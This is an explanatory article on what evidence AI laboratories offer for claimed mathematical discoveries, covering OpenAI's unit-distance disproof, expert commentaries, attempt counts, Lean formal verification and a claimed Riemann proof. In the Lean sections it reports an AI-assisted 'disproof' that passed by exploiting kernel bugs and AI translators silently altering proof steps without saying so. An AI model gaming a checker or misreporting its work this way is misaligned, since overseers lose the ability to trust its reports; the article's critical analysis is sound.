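# Evidentiary standards for AI laboratories' claims of scientific breakthroughs

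## What a laboratory claims when it announces a discovery

AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now regularly announce that their systems have produced new scientific results. A discovery claim is a public announcement of this kind. Most of the results so far are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and several settle problems that had been open for decades. Evidentiary standards are the rules, many still unwritten, for what a laboratory should show so that other people can judge a discovery claim.

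Scientists already hold one another to evidentiary standards. They referee papers, cite earlier work and describe their methods closely enough for others to repeat them. AI laboratories' discovery claims only partly fit these practices. Anyone can read a published proof, but the proof often comes from an unreleased internal model, so nobody outside the laboratory can rerun the model.

### One announcement, six assertions

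On May 20, 2026, in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) announced an answer to a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent, C/log log n, shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same must happen for every arrangement.

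The OpenAI model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The conjecture required the extra exponent to shrink to zero as n grows, so any fixed δ above zero is enough to disprove it. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, the guaranteed number of pairs per point rises by only about half each time the number of points grows a trillionfold.

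So much for the theorem. The announcement also contains a good deal about how the theorem came about, and it helps to pull the assertions apart:

1. The result is correct. OpenAI reported that a group of outside mathematicians had checked the proof.
2. The result is new. The best construction had stood essentially unchanged since 1946.
3. The result matters. OpenAI called the problem central to a subfield of mathematics and quoted Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, who called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics".
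4. The system found it with little human help. OpenAI wrote that the model solved the problem "autonomously", and that nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular. Autonomy here means how far the system worked without human choices, hints or corrections.
5. It cost so much. In May OpenAI gave no price, only a chart of success rates at different amounts of computing. Later announcements had figures: roughly $2,000 in total for the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and "millions of dollars" for a problem about fluid flow, which executives told reporters according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).
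6. The system could do it again. The chart of success rates bears on this too, since a success rate only makes sense over repeated runs.

Readers then tend to infer that the model's general ability has jumped. OpenAI encouraged this inference in its announcement, where it argued that a model able to hold a long argument together in a proof should also be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. It also predicted a serious role for AI in AI research itself. After a later and more famous result, Williams (2026) asked in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* whether the proof was an early warning of dangerously advanced AI.

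Readers can infer more than a laboratory claims, even from a careful announcement. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its Claude model had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, and stated that the model had failed to prove the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* still had to begin by explaining that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

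### How the systems work

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Companies count and price a model's output in tokens. Someone gives the model a prompt, the text that starts or steers it, and the model adds tokens one after another. Recent models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) compares the chain of thought to scratch paper.

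An agent is a language model that can act by writing commands, for example to run a calculation or look up a paper. Software called the harness carries out each command and adds the output to the model's text, and the model continues from there. The harness can also send the model further prompts, or run many copies of it and pass messages among them. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, for example, describes a test on 68 open conjectures. The harness in that test gives the model a command line, a text editor, an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and a gauge of its remaining budget, and it ends each attempt at $300 or 72 hours of work.

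A transcript is the full record of such a run, with the prompts, the model's output, its use of tools and any messages from people. Laboratories usually publish less. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released an abridged chain of thought, and Boldt points out that the company did not disclose the exact model, the prompt, or whether it had used a harness.

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A person, or increasingly an AI model, translates a theorem and its proof into Lean, a process called formalization, and the program verifies each step. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena blog, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London stresses the difference between a theorem's statement and its proof. Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the theorem in the paper.

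A safety framework is a laboratory's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and a capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Both matter here because people may take a discovery as evidence of a model's general ability. If the discovery does reveal a jump in that ability, the model may have crossed a threshold, even if few people have a use for the theorem.

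### The main claims so far

The table lists, by date of announcement, the discovery claims that come up most often in the debate. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported the last one in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

| Date | Who announced it | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff | GPT-5 solved open Erdős problems (withdrawn, because the solutions were already in the literature) |
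| May 20, 2026 | OpenAI | An internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture |
| July 10, 2026 | OpenAI | A model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, about covering networks with loops |
| July 19–20, 2026 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebraic geometry |
| About August 1, 2026 | OpenAI | An internal version of its Astra model produced ten results across mathematics and computer science |
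| September 8, 2026 | OpenAI | An internal model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down |
| November 20, 2026 | Alpöge | Work with Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers |
| November 23, 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | AI-written proofs established VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP |

### Why the assertions come apart

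A Lean check can fully establish that a proof is correct, but it provides no evidence about the AI system's autonomy, the cost of the result or whether the system could repeat it. The Lean file does not record which steps a person suggested, what the computing cost or how many runs failed beforehand.

A Lean check also doesn't establish that a result is new, since Lean would accept a proof copied from a 1970s journal as readily as an original one. The Erdős claim of October 2025 failed only because other people had already published the solutions, which were sound. The ten Astra results had a milder version of this problem. They came with Lean certificates, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

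A result can just as easily be new without being important. Thomas Bloom, who wrote *FrontierMath Erdős* with Adamczewski, runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems. They write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the site revived them, and that the solutions came from routine changes to well-known techniques. The unit distance conjecture, by contrast, was famous and had been the subject of many papers. "AI solves open Erdős problem" would be an accurate headline for either sort. A problem's fame isn't a reliable measure of the ingenuity of its solution either, because a small change that everyone had missed can solve a famous problem.

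The most important mathematical result may be weaker evidence of a model's autonomy than lesser ones. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes drew in Quanta Magazine. The Riemann proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 each came from a single prompt. Those theorems might well be better evidence of what a model does when left alone, even though the Riemann hypothesis is far more important than nearly everything else in the table. The two descriptions of the Navier–Stokes result also differ over how much the AI did by itself. OpenAI credited the proof to an internal system, while the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) emphasizes that mathematicians and AI models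 worked together. Both can be true, depending on how much weight one gives to the staff who chose the problem and directed the agents.

A low cost per success does not show that a laboratory could readily succeed again unless few of its attempts failed. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 covered the tokens needed to find the ten solutions, or $200 each on average. If the model tried only those ten problems, it succeeded every time. If it tried a thousand at the same average price, the effort cost $200,000 and worked one time in a hundred. The published figure is compatible with both. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own page, that the company had not disclosed how many problems ended without a solution. The announcement therefore lacks an attempt count, which is the number of problems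 tried and runs made, including failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

Repeatability also varies from problem to problem for the same model. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra several tries at some of their conjectures, it disproved one in all six attempts and proved another in only one of three. If a laboratory announced both results, both theorems would be correct and new, but there would be much stronger evidence that the model could repeat the first.

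The assertions are not strictly independent. Novelty and importance both depend on correctness, since a false proof is not a new theorem, and repeated unaided success would count as evidence of general ability. There is mostly no support in the other direction. The inference about general ability is the most open to challenge, because it requires autonomy, repeatability, and the further assumption that skill at proofs carries over to work where no program can check the answer. On the 68 conjectures, which Bloom selected in advance for interest and difficulty, GPT-6 Astra resolved two within the standard budget and four other models resolved none. That is a real achievement, because Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. But it suggests a narrower ability than a list of ten successes would, and it concerns only mathematics.

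### What each side wants

Laboratories that announce results from models nobody else can use say they do so to inform the public. OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it wanted to "inform the world about the pace of AI progress" and prepare people for upcoming models, and that it did not intend to claim the problem's million-dollar prize. This reason deserves to be taken seriously because, if an internal model is well ahead of anything on sale, the public has few other ways to find out. A laboratory that waited for journal review might also be reporting on a model it had already replaced.

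AI laboratories also have models to sell, and a famous theorem is good publicity. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper on the ten results, and he blamed the exaggeration on a "big PR machine". The magazine reports that the news spread quickly, while experts spent the following days working through the paper's nearly 250 pages. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and it corrected the wording of its announcement. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told the magazine that technology companies often keep key details private because of commercial interest. The magazine gives the example of Google DeepMind, which announced competition results for its AlphaProof system in 2024 but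 took more than a year to publish the methods behind them in a peer-reviewed journal.

Rivalry also leads researchers to rush their announcements. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released their own results on fluid equations earlier than planned after OpenAI heard about their work. Buckmaster apologized that one of their three papers was "AI slop".

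The critics also have interests at stake, because academic careers depend on credit. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University, who accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the ten results, was complaining about the use of his own earlier paper. His personal stake is a reason to check the complaint against the 2016 paper, which anyone can do. OpenAI's account is harder for outsiders to check.

A laboratory can fairly say that the public should not have to wait the weeks or months that experts need to judge a result's novelty and importance. Urgency is a weaker reason for leaving out the prompts, the bill and the number of failed attempts, because the laboratory can record these as it works. These details are also more informative than the theorem for anyone trying to gauge the pace of AI progress.

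## Statements from invited experts

OpenAI published the unit distance proof with commentaries by nine mathematicians from outside the company. A statement from a well-known expert is quick to obtain and easy to quote, and it influences readers who cannot follow the mathematics. Its value as evidence depends on who chose the experts and what material they could examine.

### How the proof reached the experts

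Erdős's best arrangement for the unit distance problem was a square grid, shrunk so that some diagonal distances also equal one. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives the example of a grid with spacing 1/5. A point inside that grid has 12 neighbors at distance one, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Erdős chose the spacing to make such coincidences as common as possible. Even then, the number of neighbors rises very slowly with the number of points.

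The model built a grid in a space of many dimensions and projected it onto the plane, much as a solid object casts a flat shadow. In OpenAI's write-up, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, a number f sets the dimension of the space. The projection has n points, with n at most e^(Bf), and a point has on average at least e^(γf/2) others one unit away, where B and γ are fixed positive numbers. The average is therefore at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed positive power of the number of points, which Erdős had thought impossible.

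OpenAI found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the write-up, an AI wrote the problem statement, the model answered it, and an automated grading system rated the answer as very likely correct before any employee examined it carefully. In *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch names the employees most directly involved: Lijie Chen, who ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who checked the result.

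OpenAI then privately contacted outside mathematicians and sent them a draft. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, presents a simplified proof followed by a commentary from each of the nine authors. They wrote it without the company's direct involvement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In what they call the "AI proof", the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then worked with Codex, OpenAI's software agent, to improve the exposition.

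### What OpenAI released

News reports conflict with OpenAI's document on how much of the model's work the company made public. Scientific American wrote that no outside expert had seen the original output, only an edited version of the model's train of thought. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* also reported that OpenAI had not released the output. It quoted Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, who objected that the company had disclosed nothing about its methods, "human-written prompts", training data or computing. Boldt also listed the prompt among the missing items.

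On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published the full prompt in the proof document, followed by what the company describes as a verbatim copy of the model's final response. The prompt contains a definition of the problem, a request to prove or disprove the conjecture, and a warning that partial progress does not count. It contains no hint that the conjecture is false and no mention of the branch of number theory that the solution needed.

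The critics are still right about much of the rest. The final response is about three pages long, but Scientific American reports that the model wrote hundreds of pages of reasoning before it reached an answer. OpenAI released only an abridged version of that reasoning and did not report how many problems it had tried. Ochigame's phrase about human-written prompts is also correct in a narrow sense, since an AI wrote the published prompt and OpenAI did not publish the instructions people gave that AI.

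The missing reasoning affects at least one of the commentaries. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, read the chain of thought and noticed that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. He took this as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, or a predisposition to attempt constructions. But the chain of thought was abridged, so the share spent on each approach depends on what the editor cut. If the full record contains long failed attempts to prove the conjecture, the pattern Shankar noticed is due as much to the editing as to the model.

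### Praise and reservations

OpenAI quoted Thomas Bloom at greater length than anyone else in the body of its announcement. In one quoted paragraph, Bloom answered "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether the proof taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, because number theory turned out to have more bearing on such questions than people suspected. OpenAI also quoted a later one in which he predicted similar successes in other areas.

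It skipped the two intervening paragraphs of the companion paper, where Bloom wrote that some people in the field might be "a little disappointed with how little this tells us". A proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools, and the counterexample introduced none. Bloom also wrote that the model's proof was completely valid but that researchers at OpenAI and the outside mathematicians had "significantly improved" it.

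OpenAI did not hide any of this. It linked to the companion paper and acknowledged that the mathematicians' work gave "a substantially richer picture than the original solution alone". Still, someone who read only the announcement would have formed a more favorable view than Bloom's.

Mathematicians substantially improved the model's proof. It used many prime numbers where, as Will Sawin noticed, one would do, and Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. The model's proof showed that the exponent exceeds 1, but not by how much. The simplified proof gives an excess of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, far too small to matter for any number of points that anyone could write down. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) raised the excess to 0.014 by sharpening each step. The best-known number in the story is therefore human work, and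 OpenAI credited Sawin for it.

Tim Gowers gave the clearest disclaimer, opening his commentary by stating that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory "to make a detailed assessment" and offering some tentative thoughts on the abilities of AI instead. He also gave the most quoted praise, writing that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the field's most prestigious journal, and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation".

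These two remarks are compatible. Editors ask for a quick opinion to learn whether a paper, if correct, is important enough for the journal, and leave checking the proof to a referee. Gowers was well placed to judge importance. The subheading of Scientific American's article turned his remark into a rather stronger claim, that the result is the first AI proof that a top journal would likely publish if humans had done it alone. Jacob Tsimerman's verdict supports that claim better. A number theorist who had once looked for a counterexample himself, he wrote that he would accept the paper for any journal.

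Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had nearly the opposite expertise from Gowers. He had little experience with the unit distance problem, but Sellke and Sawhney asked him to check the proof because he knew the theory of infinite class field towers, the part of number theory used to construct the high-dimensional grids. He soon convinced himself that the proof was correct, and spent much of the following weekend on possible improvements. He left it to people who knew the area better to judge the result's wider interest.

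The nine signatories were qualified to judge different parts of the announcement, so their signatures do not amount to nine endorsements of everything in it. Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard had never heard of the problem, and Victor Wang knew it mainly from lectures he had attended more than ten years earlier, but all three could check the number theory. Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős himself present the problem many times, and Bloom, who catalogs Erdős's problems, could say how much an answer mattered to the field.

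The nine also differed on how hard the problem had been. Wood believed that if someone had assembled the same group of experts a month earlier and asked for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Tsimerman had tried and failed, and warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Sawin explained why the route is hard to see. If one fixes the number system and takes more and more points from it, every choice of system gives roughly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger and larger systems would do better.

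I find Wood's claim plausible but less damaging to the model than it sounds.

Wood added that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group or ask it to look for a counterexample. Deciding where to look was a large part of the work.

### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers proposed a way to make this kind of disagreement more precise. He, Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri had been discussing what makes a mathematical problem difficult. Their rough idea is to measure a proof's difficulty by the length, in bits (zeros and ones), of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. They imagine a shared book of hints in which the most commonly useful ones have the shortest codes.

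Gowers suggested a measure something like 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time an expert needs to finish the proof with them. The first term is 2^k rather than k because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits, of which there are about a thousand for 10 bits and about a billion for 30. A proof that follows from a few standard hints scores low even if the remaining work is tedious, while a proof that depends on several unexpected ideas scores very high.

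In the companion paper he tried this out on the unit distance problem, with three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Try a sequence of number systems of increasing degree, while keeping the primes involved bounded in size. (Sawin suggested this one.)

The first hint needs only one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers thought it should count for more than that, because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. Mathematicians often give the second as advice. The third is more specific, and Sawin thought an expert might need further help even after hearing it. Gowers nevertheless guessed, "speculating wildly", that the hints were fairly short in total, and much shorter than those needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of distinct distances among n points.

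Some evidence supports his view. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. GPT-5.5 was already available to the public, so other people could repeat this experiment, which they cannot do with the internal model. Ma knew the answer when choosing the hint, which makes a good hint much easier to find. Even so, the result suggests that the internal model had only a modest lead over a public one on this problem. The published prompt is also relevant because it contains none of Gowers's three hints.

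### Journal referees and the Clay rules

When a mathematician submits a paper to a journal, an editor chooses the referees. The author usually doesn't learn their names and cannot stop the editor from consulting a rival. A hostile referee has every reason to look for a gap in the argument. If the report is unfavorable, the journal can reject the paper.

OpenAI chose the nine readers and published no list of the people it approached, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone declined or had a less favorable opinion. The nine also knew they were judging an AI's work, unlike the graders in First Proof, an outside test with blinded grading. None of this matters much for correctness, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it, but it matters more for words like "milestone" and "outstanding", because other readers might have described the work differently.

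Journals also commonly ask referees to declare conflicts of interest. The acknowledgments in the companion paper list research grants and fellowships but contain no statement on whether OpenAI paid anyone. In July 2026, two months after the announcement, Tsimerman said he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports. He announced this on the day he received the Fields Medal, so he had little need of the company's favor, and nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced what he wrote in May. But readers in May had no way to ask about such conflicts, and a one-line declaration from each of the nine would have answered the question.

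Mathematics has a much slower test for claimed solutions to its most famous problems. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the institute considers a solution for one of its $1 million prizes only if it appeared in a refereed publication of worldwide repute at least two years earlier and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The publication must have a named editorial board and an editor who knows the field well enough to find a suitable referee. To judge acceptance, the institute may consider conferences, awards and what independent researchers have published about the solution. If it decides to proceed, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.

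The rules give the author almost no role in this. The institute does not accept solutions submitted directly to it, and it ignores any supplementary material from the author. It can relax its publication requirements if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct, but it picks those experts itself, so commentaries an author solicited would probably count for little.

The institute has already had to apply these rules to a proof made with AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) appeared two weeks after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that a computer check alone does not satisfy the rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. Since the computer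 check settles correctness, the wait now mostly gives mathematicians time to absorb the argument and work out who deserves credit. Under the rules, the institute must consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and may include the people behind them in the award.

### How far the experts' word goes

OpenAI has a good defense against these objections. A journal editor would have been delighted to have these nine experts as referees. Alon had recently co-written a paper on the same problem under other definitions of distance, Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample, and Litt knew the relevant number theory. Most journals would have had only a few referees and waited months for their reports, whereas the nine finished within about two weeks of the model's run. They also signed their names, so a mistake would have embarrassed them publicly. They were free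 to include unflattering remarks, such as Wood's complaint that the model's paper failed to credit closely related ideas.

Most importantly, the invited experts published a proof. An editor has to trust a referee's report, but anyone who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory can check the simplified argument, which takes only a few pages. The experts checked the correctness of the unit distance result at least as well as a journal would have.

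It is less clear that this would work for other results. Wang observed that the participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a somewhat longer argument. The ten results that OpenAI announced in August filled nearly 250 pages. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. A company with a famous theorem can get nine eminent mathematicians to set aside their other work, but it can't do so every week, and an unknown researcher with a long proof may not be able to do so at all.

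Expert statements are also good evidence that a result is interesting, if readers see the reservations along with the praise. They are much weaker evidence that the AI worked autonomously, but Gasarch's post in Computational Complexity shows how easily readers can treat them as strong evidence of it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, had argued that the proof was AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. Gasarch thought the question was hard, and settled it by writing that he trusted Alon and colleagues.

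The nine experts wrote that the model had produced the proof in one shot, and Gowers wrote that it had worked without human intervention after receiving the problem. But OpenAI contacted them only after the run was over, so on this point they were repeating what the company had told them. The company may well have told them the truth, and the neutral wording of the prompt is some evidence that it did. An expert's reputation for judging proofs adds nothing to that evidence, because the proof would look the same if an employee had restarted the model 50 times or suggested the key idea.

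The nine also could not have determined from the proof what the computation cost or how reliably the model could repeat the result. Outsiders know about repeatability only from OpenAI's own chart, on which the model succeeds about half the time at the largest budget. Wood wrote in the companion paper that the result does not show "all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong. She added that mathematicians who had used such models knew about those failures from experience, but other readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The nine would have needed the complete transcript and a record of the other attempts to say anything firsthand about how the model reached its answer.

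## Proofs that a computer can check

The nine mathematicians checked the unit distance proof by reading it. Nobody could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that way, because Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, released it on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no explanatory paper. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library still vouched for the proof the next day, because computers had checked every step.

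### How Lean verifies a proof

A Lean file consists mostly of definitions and theorems. A definition builds a new concept from older ones, for example by defining an even number as twice some whole number. Most authors import Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

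A theorem has a name, a statement and a proof. Dan Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces programmers to Lean with a very small one:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after. Here `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof that the author hasn't written yet. Replacing it with `rfl`, a command for showing that two sides are the same, completes the theorem.

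Commands like `rfl` build a proof term, which Lean then checks. Lean treats a statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a theorem, Lean works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.

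The kernel, a small part of Lean, makes this comparison. The rest of Lean and the AI model that wrote the file can produce nonsense without doing harm as long as the kernel rejects it, so people can rely on a checked proof without trusting the model.

Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem, which are assumptions it uses without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third is a technical rule for treating equivalent objects as one. A leftover `sorry` appears in the list as an extra axiom, so a short printout can expose a gap anywhere in millions of lines. Lean's logic is fairly conventional. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that mathematicians can translate ordinary set theory into this kind of logic, and can translate the logic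 into set theory if they assume that some very large infinite sets exist.

### Statements that mean less than they seem

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Miltiadis Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, set a deliberate trap to show how this can go wrong. It concerns Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. A theorem along the same lines looks like this:

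```
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 6 − 20 is 0. This makes it easy to prove the statement here, that for every even n from 6 upward there are primes p and q with p + q − n = 0. The equation holds whenever p + q is at most n, so the pair 3 and 3 always works. A hurried reader could mistake the statement for Goldbach's conjecture, which requires p + q to equal n.

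Six kernel checks correctly accepted Karazoupis's version, because the weaker statement is true. Karazoupis then tried the pair on 999,998 even numbers using exact arithmetic, and it gave the wrong sum for every number except 6.

A misstatement can also be too strong. In the post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement, so this kind of error is less dangerous than a statement that is too weak, which can have a valid proof.

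Someone who knows Lean would notice either mistake in a two-line statement, but many statements are far longer. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines in an AI-generated library. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups in it.

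Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on October 6, 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not contain the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. The same problem occurs in small projects. When the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reviewed its own 26 Lean files, six kernels accepted them all, but thirteen descriptions on the site overstated what the files proved.

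A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. An AI model that translates a paper into Lean can repair or replace a step without reporting the change. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, among others. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but people who want to learn from the paper may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

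### Faults in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), but the disproof was wrong and relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

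Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean lets users define new types that contain other types, and the kernel processes such a definition by building an auxiliary type. If the inner type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. A user could put a malformed expression there and prove False, from which any statement follows. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the malformed expression. Kumar's code avoided that stage by using metaprogramming to send definitions directly to the kernel.

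On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug also got past comparator, a tool for confirming that a proof matches a given statement.

More worryingly, the disproof had passed a second checker, nanoda. Chris Bailey wrote this independent kernel in a different programming language so that it would be unlikely to share Lean's faults. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but a week-old version had a separate bug that let it through. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

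In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt that second checkers are useful. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the original kernel missed, and compared using one to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. De Moura drew the opposite lesson, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. His postmortem also includes evidence that Paulson, writing two days earlier, did not have. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. A second checker is clearly useful, provided that people keep it up to date.

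AI is now used both to find faults in Lean's kernel and to build safeguards against them. The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three further soundness problems, which developers found by attacking the kernel with AI and then fixed. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean would come with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, together with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults, so the developers made a version in the language Rust, con-ron, which relies on different software. This assurance is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different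 histories, and these were in place five weeks before the Riemann proof arrived.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on a single line. The hypothesis can also be stated in terms of counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating the number up to any x. The hypothesis is true exactly when the formula is never off by more than a fixed multiple of √x · log x.

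In August 2026, Anthropic reported a partial result that raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The company released it with a paper, a short note for experts and a Lean proof, after two of its mathematicians had studied the argument. The claimed proof of the full hypothesis came with much less explanation. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge, a number theorist who was a junior fellow at Harvard before he joined Anthropic, posted the Lean code with a four-page note. The code also proves a generalization that covers primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

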